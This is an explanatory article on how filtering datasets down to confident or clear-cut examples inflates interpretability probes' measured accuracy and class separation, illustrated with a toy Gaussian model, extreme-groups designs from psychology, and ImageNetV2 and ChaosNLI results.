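# Confidence-filtered datasets and inflated separability in interpretability research

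## Probes, separability and how datasets lose their borderline cases

Interpretability research studies how trained machine-learning models work internally. Researchers often ask whether a language model represents a concept, such as truth, sentiment or danger, in a form that a simple method can detect. To find out, they often use a probe, a small classifier that they train on the numbers the model computes internally. If the probe tells positive film reviews from negative ones 95% of the time, they conclude that the model separates the two classes well.

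That figure depends on which reviews were in the test set. A confidence filter is any rule that keeps only the examples on which human annotators, a judge model or the studied model are confident, in agreement or correct. Such a filter keeps strongly positive and strongly negative reviews but removes lukewarm ones such as "It was fine, I suppose". A high score on the remaining reviews may not show how well the probe would do on the lukewarm ones.

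### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Llama 2-7B-Chat, which Braun (2026) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each activation is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and researchers can study whether the model represents a concept by looking at where the points lie.

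*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual probing procedure. Researchers run labeled examples through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier to predict each label from the activation alone, leaving the model itself unchanged. Then they test the classifier on examples not used in training. High accuracy suggests that the activations carry information about the label.

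Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE" with positive or negative adjectives and recorded the activation at the adjective. Their simplest probe, the mean-difference probe, is the average activation of the positive sentences minus that of the negative sentences. This difference is a direction in activation space, and a new sentence's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction.

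Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two positive reviews have activations (4, 2) and (6, 4), and two negative ones have (1, 3) and (3, 5). The class means are (5, 3) and (2, 4), so the direction from negative to positive is (3, −1). Along it, the positive reviews score 10 and 14, and the negative ones score 0 and 4. The point halfway between the class means scores 7, which is a natural threshold. The review "The film was fine", with an activation of (3.5, 3.4), scores 7.1, so the probe classifies it as positive by a margin of only 0.1.

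A logistic-regression probe also multiplies the activation by a set of weights, w, but it learns the weights through repeated correction. It turns the score into a probability that the sentence is positive, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)), where a is the activation and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the total penalty small, where the penalty is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Each example shifts the weights in proportion to the gap between p and the true label (1 or 0). If the activations are of similar size, a lukewarm positive review at 0.55 (a gap of 0.45) shifts the weights 45 times as much as a rave at 0.99 (a gap of 0.01).

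Filtering lukewarm reviews out of the training data only shifts the two class averages, because every example counts equally in an average. But for logistic regression, those reviews are among the most influential examples.

Logistic regression and mean-difference probes often give similar results, though Braun points out that logistic regression can find a better dividing direction when the class means are a poor guide. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means identical. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also found small performance gaps in medical question answering, except on one shifted writing style, where the mean-difference probe did better in all four models.

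### Measuring separability

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. It combines two rates that are worth considering separately. The true-positive rate is the share of positive examples that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that do. Raising the threshold lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged.

AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In the toy data, both positive reviews score higher than both negative ones, so the AUROC is 1.0.

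A probe can have a good AUROC and still detect poorly at a strict threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to spot conversations in which an AI's output could lead to serious harm. Mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. Even 1% is not especially strict, since a service with a million harmless messages a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day. The detection rate at a strict threshold depends on the few negative examples with the highest scores. These are likely to include harmless messages that look a bit dangerous, which are the kind a confidence filter removes.

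The last measure is the distance between the class means in units of within-class spread. Braun gives the standard formula:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances here are those of the scores in each class. In the toy data, the means are 12 and 2 and each class has a standard deviation of 2, so d′ is 5. Removing the reviews near the threshold increases d′ because it moves the means further apart and usually narrows the spread within each class.

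### Four routes to a filtered dataset

The simplest filter is annotator agreement. For example, five people might label a thousand restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and the researcher might keep only the 700 on which all five agree. This removes borderline reviews such as "Decent for the price". The practice is much older than current probing work. *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for hate-speech detectors, dropped cases on which fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label.

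Filtering by agreement removes fewer guesses than you might expect, because two people who are both guessing between two labels will agree half the time. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) describes a case where two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of those 900 agreements could be due to chance. More annotators help a lot, since five people guessing at random all agree only about 6% of the time.

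A judge model can replace the annotators. For example, it might score 5,000 customer emails for anger from 1 to 10, and the researcher might keep only those scored 1, 2, 9 or 10. The judge's scores then determine which emails are dropped as borderline, and people might choose different ones. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared a judge's sorting of responses by personality trait with ratings from four human annotators. The annotators rated 79% of the responses that the filter kept as showing the intended trait, 15% as ambiguous and 6% as showing the opposite trait.

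The filter can also be the studied model itself. A researcher asks it whether each of 2,000 statements about rivers is true, and builds the probe's dataset from the 1,500 it gets right. This removes the statements the model has not learned, along with many it has only partly learned. How many uncertain cases remain depends on the cutoff. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, kept emails on which the model favored the correct answer by any margin. They call this permissive, and suggest a minimum margin that would remove the uncertain cases too.

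The remaining route is to collect only clear-cut examples from the start. A researcher takes 500 dangerous requests from a crime forum and 500 harmless ones from a cookery site, or asks a language model to write 500 blatantly flattering replies and 500 blunt ones. A question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix appears in neither the forum set nor the cookery set. Because nobody discards any examples, the paper has no filtering step for a reader to notice.

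Collecting each class from a different source creates another problem, because the sources also differ in other ways. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took deductive, inductive and abductive problems from three separate benchmarks, and a probe told them apart with 100% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted from the activations whatever a linear fit could predict from the source, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance was 33.3%.

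They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, which is a stronger claim than this test supports. Every deductive problem came from one source and every inductive problem from another, so subtracting the source also subtracts any real difference between the kinds of reasoning, and the separation was more or less guaranteed to collapse. The subtraction does show that a dataset built this way can't be used to determine whether the separation came from format or from the kind of reasoning. Their steering experiments, in which the probe's directions affected the model no more than random ones did, are separate evidence for their view.

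### Borderline, undefined, hard and mislabelled examples

The missing examples are of several kinds, and each kind needs its own test.

"The film was fine" is a borderline example. It is positive to an intermediate degree, and careful people disagree about its class. Accuracy is the wrong measure for such examples because they have no single correct answer. A better test compares the probe's output with the soft label, the share of annotators who chose each class. If 60% of annotators call a review positive, the probe should give a probability near 0.6 rather than 0.99.

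"The film runs for 112 minutes" expresses no sentiment, so neither label applies and the example is undefined. Testing a probe on it means adding a third class, or at least checking what the probe does when both labels are wrong. Undefined and borderline examples can easily get similar scores. When Tigges and colleagues sorted words from ordinary web text by their position along the sentiment direction and had GPT-4 label them, neutral words filled the middle, with no gradual fade from positive to negative. So a score near the threshold might mean that the text is slightly positive or that it has nothing to do with sentiment, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

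"I have rarely been so happy to see the credits roll" is a hard example, meaning one with a clear correct label that a model tends to miss. Any attentive reader knows the review is negative, but the word "happy" may mislead a model. Ordinary accuracy is a good test for such examples. Some of the literature uses "hard" differently. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call an item hard when annotators cannot label it reliably, which is closer to what "borderline" means here.

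If an annotator meant to click "positive" for "I loved every minute" and hit the wrong button, the example is simply mislabelled and needs correcting before anyone uses it in a test.

The available counts suggest that mistakes explain only a minority of annotator disagreements, though researchers who filter by agreement often describe the step as removing noise. For one dataset of tweets, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) reports that careless annotation explained less than 1% of disagreements, missing information around 15%, ambiguous text 20% and subjective judgment over 65%. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses, in which over 30% of the items contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. These are subjective tasks, and the share of mistakes may well be higher where the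 labels are more factual. In any case, separating mistakes from other disagreements takes extra work. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, does it by asking annotators to explain their labels and then to validate the explanations.

### Reasons to filter, and which set to filter

There are decent reasons to filter, the most obvious being reliable labels. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that disputed items do not belong in a benchmark, because nobody can score an answer fairly without knowing the correct label. In their example of 900 agreed items with up to 125 lucky guesses among them, two equally good algorithms could differ by 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test, through chance alone. *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) restricted its main test sets to items with perfect agreement for much the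 same reason, to keep "gray zone" cases from obscuring a comparison between models.

Another reason to filter is construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it claims to measure. If a model gives the wrong year for the completion of the Eiffel Tower, it may be lying or it may not know, and only the lie belongs in the positive class for a dishonesty probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't under pressure to say something else.

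Cost is another reason datasets lose their borderline cases. A researcher might compile two lists of obvious cases in an afternoon. Ai2's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data* notes that difficult data is generally noisier and more expensive to collect, and that even experts in fields like medicine and law give noisy answers to hard questions.

A clean benchmark can rank two probes fairly and still poorly predict how either will perform on ordinary traffic, so the filtered score should not be quoted as if it covered the whole concept.

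It also matters a lot whether the filter removes items from the training set or the test set, because only filtering the training set changes the probe. Filtering the test set changes what the score describes. *Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) compares the two using an ordinary text classifier, without language-model activations. Twenty annotators judged whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to earlier ones. Items with at most two or at least 17 "yes" votes counted as easy, and the table includes only those disputed items that had a majority of at least 60%.

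| Training set | Accuracy on easy test items | Accuracy on disputed test items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items only | 0.781 | 0.643 |
| Easy and disputed items | 0.764 | 0.654 |

Changing the training set moved accuracy by less than 0.02 in either column, while changing the test set moved it by 0.11 or more. Training on easy items alone slightly raised accuracy on the easy test items and slightly lowered it on the disputed ones. A researcher can train on only the easy items and still report accuracy on the full test set, including the disputed items.

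An older and better-known worry about probing is that the probe may learn the task by itself or rely on surface cues. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word a random label that a probe could only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the network's success on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model. Filtering is a different problem because it concerns which inputs the researcher tested. A probe could pass a control task by reading a property that the model does represent, even if the dataset contained no borderline examples.

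## A calculation of what filtering does to accuracy and cluster distance

Discarding borderline items can raise a probe's accuracy by 17 percentage points without changing the probe or the model it is trained on. A toy model with one adjustable number can explain this increase.

### The model

Suppose every film review has a degree of positivity, z. A neutral review has z = 0, a rave might have z = 2, and a harsh review might have z = −2. Across reviews, z follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so lukewarm reviews are common and extreme ones are rare. The correct label is "positive" when z is above 0 and "negative" when it is below 0.

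The probe gives each review a score:

s = ρz + √(1−ρ²)·ε

Here ε is noise, a second standard normal variable unrelated to z. ε stands for everything else that affects the score, such as the review's length or topic. The correlation between score and degree is ρ, which lies between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "positive" when s is above zero.

If ρ = 0.7, then s = 0.7z + 0.714ε. For a review with z = 0.1, positivity adds only 0.07 to s, which is small compared with the noise, so the probe labels the review correctly 54% of the time. This rises to 84% at z = 1 and 97.5% at z = 2. In general, the chance of a correct label is Φ(ρ|z|/√(1−ρ²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

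The average over all reviews has a neat geometric solution. Plot each review as a point with coordinates z and ε. The cloud of points is round, with no preferred direction. The true label changes across the line z = 0, and the probe's prediction changes across the line s = 0. Both lines pass through the center, and the angle between them is arccos(ρ). The probe is wrong only in the two opposite wedges between the lines. *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) gives the rule for such wedges: the probability of landing in one is its angle divided by 2π. Two wedges give an error rate of arccos(ρ)/π, so

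accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is a form of what *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) calls Sheppard's theorem. For ρ = 0.7, the angle is about 45.6 degrees. Dividing it by 180 degrees gives an error rate of 25.3%, so the accuracy is 74.7%.

### Removing the middle

If a researcher keeps only the reviews more than one standard deviation from neutral in either direction, 31.7% of the data remains. Accuracy is 91.7% on the kept reviews and 66.8% on the discarded ones. Weighted by the number of reviews in each group, these average to 74.7%, the accuracy on the full dataset.

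Filtering also increases the distance between the classes. The average positive review has z = 0.80 before filtering and z = 1.53 after. Multiplying by 0.7 gives average scores of 0.56 and 1.07. The negative class has the same averages with the opposite sign, so the gap between the class means grows from 1.12 to 2.14. The standard deviation within each class shrinks a little, from 0.83 to 0.78. The gap divided by the standard deviation, d′, rises from 1.35 to 2.74, nearly all because the means move apart. AUROC rises from 0.83 to about 0.975.

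The same filter has these effects at other values of ρ:

| ρ | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, kept items | d′, all items | d′, kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59.7% | 68.2% | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 80.3% | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| 0.7 | 74.7% | 91.7% | 1.35 | 2.74 |
| 0.9 | 85.6% | 99.6% | 2.06 | 4.63 |

Filtering roughly doubles the cluster distance in every row. A probe with ρ = 0.5 scores 80.3% on filtered reviews, while a much better probe with ρ = 0.7 scores 74.7% on all reviews. Anyone comparing those two numbers across two papers would conclude that the weaker probe is better.

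Filtering changes the mix of reviews but not the representation. A review with z = 1.5 has the same activation and the same score whether or not the lukewarm reviews are in the dataset. The probe is also just as likely to label it correctly, and one extra unit of positivity still adds 0.7 to the average score.

A plot of the scores can still look very different after filtering. Over all reviews, s follows a single bell curve that peaks at zero, where a review is as likely to be positive as negative. Over the filtered reviews, it has two humps with a shallow dip between them. A reader who saw only the filtered plot might well conclude that the model sorts reviews into two groups. Preacher and Rucker (2002) list "the false impression that latent groups exist" among the known drawbacks of splitting a continuous measure in two, and discarding the middle first strengthens that impression.

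### Extreme groups in psychology

Psychologists have used this kind of selection for more than a century and have argued about it for much of that time. In 1900 Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) describes how researchers select people with extreme scores on one variable, often the top and bottom quarters, and study how that variable relates to another.

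In the toy model, removing the middle values of z raises the correlation between s and z from 0.70 to about 0.84. The variance of z rises from 1 to 2.53 while the noise doesn't change, so positivity accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores. Preacher and colleagues found the same effect in simulations that dropped the middle third or half of the data. Preacher (2015) adds in *Extreme Groups Designs* that the inflation is largest for correlations near 0.5 and shrinks as the correlation approaches 0 or 1.

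If the relationship is a straight line, removing the middle of the data doesn't change the expected value of the raw regression slope (0.7 here). It does distort standardized measures, such as a correlation or d′, because they divide by a spread that the filtering changes.

It is possible to undo the inflation. Preacher and colleagues point to an old correction for a changed range. If r is the correlation in the kept data and u is the standard deviation of z in the full data divided by that in the kept data, the full correlation is

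r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.84 and u = 0.63, the correction recovers 0.70. It requires knowing how widely z varies in the full population, which a researcher who collected only obvious cases cannot estimate from the dataset. The 2005 paper reports no recent study that had applied the correction.

They advise using the full range by default. Researchers who only have the resources to study extreme cases should justify the choice, keep the scores as numbers instead of turning them into "high" and "low", and avoid presenting the standardized effect as a fact about the population. However, for a fixed number of cases, extreme ones give a test more statistical power to detect whether an effect exists, which makes them a reasonable choice for a pilot study.

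Researchers get that benefit only if they collect just the extremes from the start. Preacher and colleagues are much more critical of post hoc subgrouping, which means collecting everything and then deleting the middle. It saves no money, since the data already exist, and it usually lowers statistical power. Dropping reviews after five people have labeled them is post hoc subgrouping. Taking dangerous requests from a crime forum and harmless ones from a cookery site is closer to a true extreme-groups design.

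The 2005 paper shows that on a typical questionnaire, scores in the middle are more reliable than scores at either end, although these designs are often defended on the grounds that middle scores are unreliable. In its worked example of a 15-item scale, reliability was 0.42 in the middle half of the population and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Combining the two outer quarters gave 0.88, but only because removing the middle had inflated the true variation between people.

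This argument applies only partly to probing. A scale may measure a lukewarm review's position quite precisely, but the sign of that position is still the easiest to get wrong because a small error can flip it. The worry about unreliable labels near the boundary is therefore legitimate, but it is a reason to record how positive or negative a review is, when annotators can say, before considering whether to delete it.

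### Selecting on the model's own correctness

Filtering on z removes reviews based on their own properties. Many probing studies instead keep the items the studied model answers correctly, and that filter also depends on the noise.

Suppose the model's own answer is the sign of s, the same quantity the probe reads. Three reviews show how the two filters differ:

| z | ε | s | Filter on z | Filter on correctness |
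|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5 | 0.50 | Discards | Keeps |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.22 | Discards | Discards |
| 1.5 | −2.0 | −0.38 | Keeps, as an error | Discards |

The correctness filter removes every review whose noise pushed the score to the wrong side, however clear the review was. It also keeps borderline reviews whose noise pushed the score in the right direction. With ρ = 0.7 it keeps 74.7% of the data, far more than the filter on z, but the probe's accuracy on what remains is 100% and d′ is 2.91. Unlike the filter on z, it also changes the slope, which rises from 0.70 to 0.83.

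The contrast is greatest when ρ = 0 and the score contains no information about positivity. Filtering on z leaves accuracy at 50% and d′ at zero, as it should. Filtering on correctness keeps the half of the reviews that were classified correctly by chance, which raises accuracy to 100% and d′ to 2.65.

Statisticians call this problem double dipping, which means using the same data for selection and for the analysis that follows. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cautions against sweeping claims that using data twice is always invalid. It quotes a narrower condition from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, that the problem arises when the test statistic is "not inherently independent of the selection criteria under the null hypothesis". Here the null hypothesis is ρ = 0, under which the test statistic is independent of the filter on z but not of the filter on correctness.

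A probe and a model rarely share all of their noise. The model may compute its answer at a later layer from other parts of the activation. Let m be the quantity behind the model's answer, also correlated 0.7 with z. SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* gives the formula for the chance that three such variables are all positive. Doubling it, to count the all-negative case as well, gives the chance that probe and model are both right:

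1/4 + (arcsin ρ(s,z) + arcsin ρ(m,z) + arcsin ρ(s,m)) / 2π

Dividing by the model's accuracy of 74.7% gives the probe's accuracy on the items the model got right. This is 77.4% if the two noises are unrelated, 84.4% if they are correlated at 0.5, and 100% if they are identical. With unrelated noises, the inflation is mild, the filter works only through z by favoring clearer reviews, and the slope stays at 0.70. The size of the distortion therefore depends on the correlation between the noises, which can't be determined from a filtered dataset because the items the model got wrong are missing.

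Training on correct items also confounds the stimulus with the response, a problem neuroscientists know from decoding brain activity. In *Sound identity is represented robustly in auditory cortex during perceptual constancy*, animals learned to respond left or right depending on which vowel they heard. On correct trials, each vowel always went with the same response, so a decoder could have used either. Decoding was significantly worse on error trials.

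*Dissociating sensory from decision processes in human perceptual decision making* gives more direct evidence, from people judging whether a visual pattern was present in noise. Decoders trained only on correct decisions distinguished early between hits and misses, which differ only in the decision, but not between misses and correct rejections, which differ only in the stimulus. Decoders trained on separate recordings, in which only the stimulus varied, showed the reverse pattern. A truth probe trained on a model's correct answers could similarly be detecting which answer the model chose.

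### When the inflation shrinks or vanishes

The toy model assumes a concept with many middle cases. This also holds for distributions other than the normal. *Noise in Classification* (2020) notes that for log-concave distributions, a family that includes the normal, a large fraction of items lies in a band around the decision boundary.

Filtering barely inflates accuracy or d′ when the examples already form two well-separated clusters. Suppose the reviews cluster around z = 2 and z = −2, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 2.3% of them then fall within one unit of neutral. With the same scoring rule as before, discarding those raises accuracy from 96.1% to 96.5% and d′ from 3.52 to 3.61. Texts in French or German probably form clusters like these, but flattering and unflattering replies probably don't. The share of natural examples that the filter discards is a decent first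 check for inflation. It was 68% for the bell curve and 2.3% here.

The inflation also disappears if the concept is graded but the representation isn't. A model might represent every review as either positive or negative, with a lukewarm review represented as strongly as a rave. A probe with 91.7% accuracy on clear reviews would then have the same accuracy on all reviews. Alternatively, the score might track positivity only among clear reviews and be pure noise in the middle, in which case overall accuracy would be 63.2%. The toy model, in which the score varies linearly with z, gives 74.7%. All three representations produce the same filtered result, which illustrates Preacher and colleagues' warning that the extremes cannot show the shape of the relationship between them. This also limits the correction formula, which assumes a linear relationship.

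Noise in the filter reduces the inflation without removing it. Suppose annotators' ratings correlate 0.8 with the true degree, and the researcher uses those ratings both to label reviews and to discard the middle. The probe's correlation with the ratings is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Its measured accuracy is 68.9% on all reviews and 83.8% on the kept ones, and d′ after filtering is 1.97 instead of 2.74. The inflation is smaller because some reviews rated as extreme are not. In one simulation by Preacher and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.8 between two measurements of the same people, only 69% of those in the top or bottom quarter on the first measurement were in the same quarter on the second. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* also reports simulations in which such misclassification shrinks the differences between groups on other measures.

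The two errors act in opposite directions but don't cancel, since the filtered accuracy of 83.8% is still well above the 74.7% that the probe achieves against the true labels. The calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are unrelated to the probe's. If a judge model rates the examples and is misled by the same surface features as the probe, the filter also selects on ε, and the distortion becomes more like that in the correctness case.

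With several ordered classes, filtering raises accuracy more for some classes than for others. Suppose reviews have one to five stars, with boundaries at z = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the probe divides its score by 0.7 before applying the same boundaries. No three-star review can be more than 0.5 from a boundary. The probe correctly labels about 36% of three-star reviews and only 38% of those at the exact center of the band, so even a very strict filter barely raises their accuracy. One-star and five-star reviews can be far from any boundary, so filtering can raise their accuracy a great deal. Keeping only the extremes of the whole scale creates a different problem, because it turns a five-way task into a two-way one. Unordered classes such as news topics behave more like the two-class model, with borderline cases between each pair.

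Filtering can also be harmless when a deployed system passes the probe's uncertain cases to a human, because accuracy on the confident cases is then the right number to report for the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) works out when discarding low-confidence predictions raises accuracy. For a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve and an even mixture of two bell curves, accuracy rises steadily as the filter tightens if it starts at 50% or more, and falls steadily if it starts below. The paper also extends the result to skewed versions that cover the toy model. In that model, keeping only the reviews with scores more than one standard deviation from zero gives the same 91.7% accuracy as filtering on z, because s and z are interchangeable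 in the formula.

In their experiments, tightening the filter raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but not every group benefited equally. On photographs of celebrities, a classifier predicting hair color had come to rely partly on gender. Accuracy fell for the group with the lowest accuracy, because the classifier was most confident where relying on gender led to the wrong answer. On a three-way language task, discarding half the predictions raised accuracy for the worst group from 65% to 75%, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%.

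## Experiments that vary annotator agreement or case severity

The toy model predicts that a classifier will score higher on clearer items even if the classifier doesn't change. Researchers have tested this on real data, with image classifiers, language models answering questions, and medical tests, by keeping the task fixed and varying how clear the test items are. These experiments show that the effect is real and often large, but none of them involves probes, so they can't show how large it is for probes.

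### Image classifiers and ImageNetV2

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne", and was the main benchmark for image classifiers in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, to find out whether classifiers would do as well on new photographs. They gathered candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original, then showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that belonged to a named class. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it.

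The researchers drew three versions of the test set from this pool, each with ten images per class. MatchedFrequency copies the spread of selection frequencies in the original test set. Threshold0.7 samples from images that at least 70% of workers picked, and TopImages contains the ten images per class that workers picked most often. The researchers also checked every version and removed mislabeled images. The table shows their results, along with scores for ResNet-50, a common network, from *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022).

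| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | 63.3% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | 72.7% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | 78.1% |

The average model scored 13.9 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (from 2012) and a few networks built to match it. Workers picked the MatchedFrequency images 73% of the time on average, so the dataset did not consist mainly of dubious photographs.

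The ranking of the models barely changed between the original test set and MatchedFrequency. Recht and colleagues propose a simple model to explain this, closely related to the toy model of film reviews. In their model, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). Easier images raise every classifier's score without changing the order.

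Workers had picked the MatchedFrequency images slightly more often than the original ones (0.73 against 0.71), yet accuracy on them was almost 12 points lower. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of this drop to noise in the selection frequencies.

They explain the problem with coins. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and those in another are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. About one fair coin in 1,000 will do this. Its record will match a rigged coin's, but it will land heads only about five times in the next ten flips. The Flickr pool contained many images that matched their class poorly, so an image from it with a high score from ten workers was fairly likely to have been lucky. The original ImageNet images came from a much better pool,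 because they had already passed one round of selection.

Engstrom and colleagues also calculate the size of the error in a simplified case. If the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original test set, then matching with n workers per image gives a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, the share with the intended distribution is 71% for ten workers and 91% for 40.

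They then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the MatchedFrequency ones, so the new images were less clear after all. After correcting for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of their estimated 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

This is a serious criticism of the comparison between the old and new test sets, but it strengthens the link between agreement and accuracy. A 4.5-point difference in average selection frequency went with a difference of about 8 points in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues also found that noisy frequencies make accuracy look too high on unclear images and too low on clear ones, so the true relationship is steeper than the measured one. The same problem affects any filter that relies on a few annotators.

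### ChaosNLI, from BERT to current language models

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 annotations for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. From SNLI and MNLI, they chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The third dataset, αNLI, asks which of two explanations better accounts for how a story ends.

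Annotators had to pass a short test before starting, and the researchers blocked those who did badly on hidden items with an obvious answer, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement. In one item, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second says the person is "falling to safety". Fifty annotators thought the second sentence followed from the first, and fifty thought it was neutral.

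Nie and colleagues sorted the items by how much the annotators agreed and tested BERT, RoBERTa and several other models of the time. Accuracy was around 90% on the items with the most agreement and around 50% on those with the least, where some models did worse than a chance baseline.

Those models are old, but later ones show the same pattern. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. The largest ones were often nearly perfect on high-agreement items, and their accuracy fell as annotators disagreed more. The researchers also read 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model got "wrong" and found some ambiguity in every one.

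*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. All nine got the same 51 MNLI items wrong. Of these, 36 were in the third of items where human annotators disagreed most, and five were in the third where they disagreed least. Stronger models have been released since.

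Extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of seven open models before and after a long chain of reasoning. Accuracy rose for every model on SNLI and αNLI, but on MNLI it fell for five of the seven.

### How much of the drop comes from the labels

One objection is that the models may do fine on disputed items and score low because the labels are close to arbitrary. If 60% of annotators say yes to an item, no classifier can match a randomly chosen annotator on it more than 60% of the time.

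How much this matters depends on what counts as the correct answer. Take an ideal classifier that always gives the answer most people would give to a yes-or-no question. The table shows how often it would match three kinds of label, counting ties as misses:

| Share of people who would say yes | One random annotator | Majority of 5 annotators | Majority of 100 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 82% |
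| 60% | 60% | 68% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

With five annotators, even a perfect classifier loses a lot of accuracy on disputed items, so low accuracy on such a test set could come from a bad model or bad labels. Using a hundred annotators mostly fixes the problem, except for items close to a tie.

ChaosNLI can therefore give a partial answer. Nie and colleagues also asked 100 new people to label 200 items from each part, and checked how often the majority of this new panel matched the original majority. The comparison with the best single model in each study looks like this:

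| Part of ChaosNLI | Best model in Nie and colleagues | Best model in Kohli | New human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 64% | 72% | 86% |
| SNLI | 79% | 84% | 94% |
| αNLI | 85% | 91% | 97% |

On the MNLI part, the new panel missed 14% of the labels and Kohli's best model missed 28%, so unstable labels could account for roughly half of the model's errors. For SNLI and αNLI, the share is a little over a third. These are probably overestimates, because the new panel's majority is noisy too and an ideal classifier would miss fewer labels. The shares are also rough because the samples differ.

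At least some of the gap seems to come from the models. But the panel's results cover each part as a whole, so they don't show how much of the fall from 90% to 50% comes from the labels. It's also unclear how much the models' errors reflect a lack of understanding. Nie and colleagues trained their models on the task, while Kohli gave the models a one-line question with no examples. A model might understand both sentences and still draw the line between "follows" and "neutral" in a different place from the annotators.

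Another way to avoid the problem is to compare a model's answers with soft labels. Kohli compared the shares of the nine models' votes with the human shares, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. The average distance was 0.19 for the third of items with the most agreement and 0.35 for the third with the least. Part of this increase comes from having only nine votes. The votes of nine randomly chosen people would differ from the population's shares by about 0.14 on average for an item that splits the population 50–50 between two labels, and by 0 for a unanimous one. Madaan and colleagues removed this effect by using the models' probabilities instead of votes, and still found the probabilities much further from the human shares than two groups of people are from each other.

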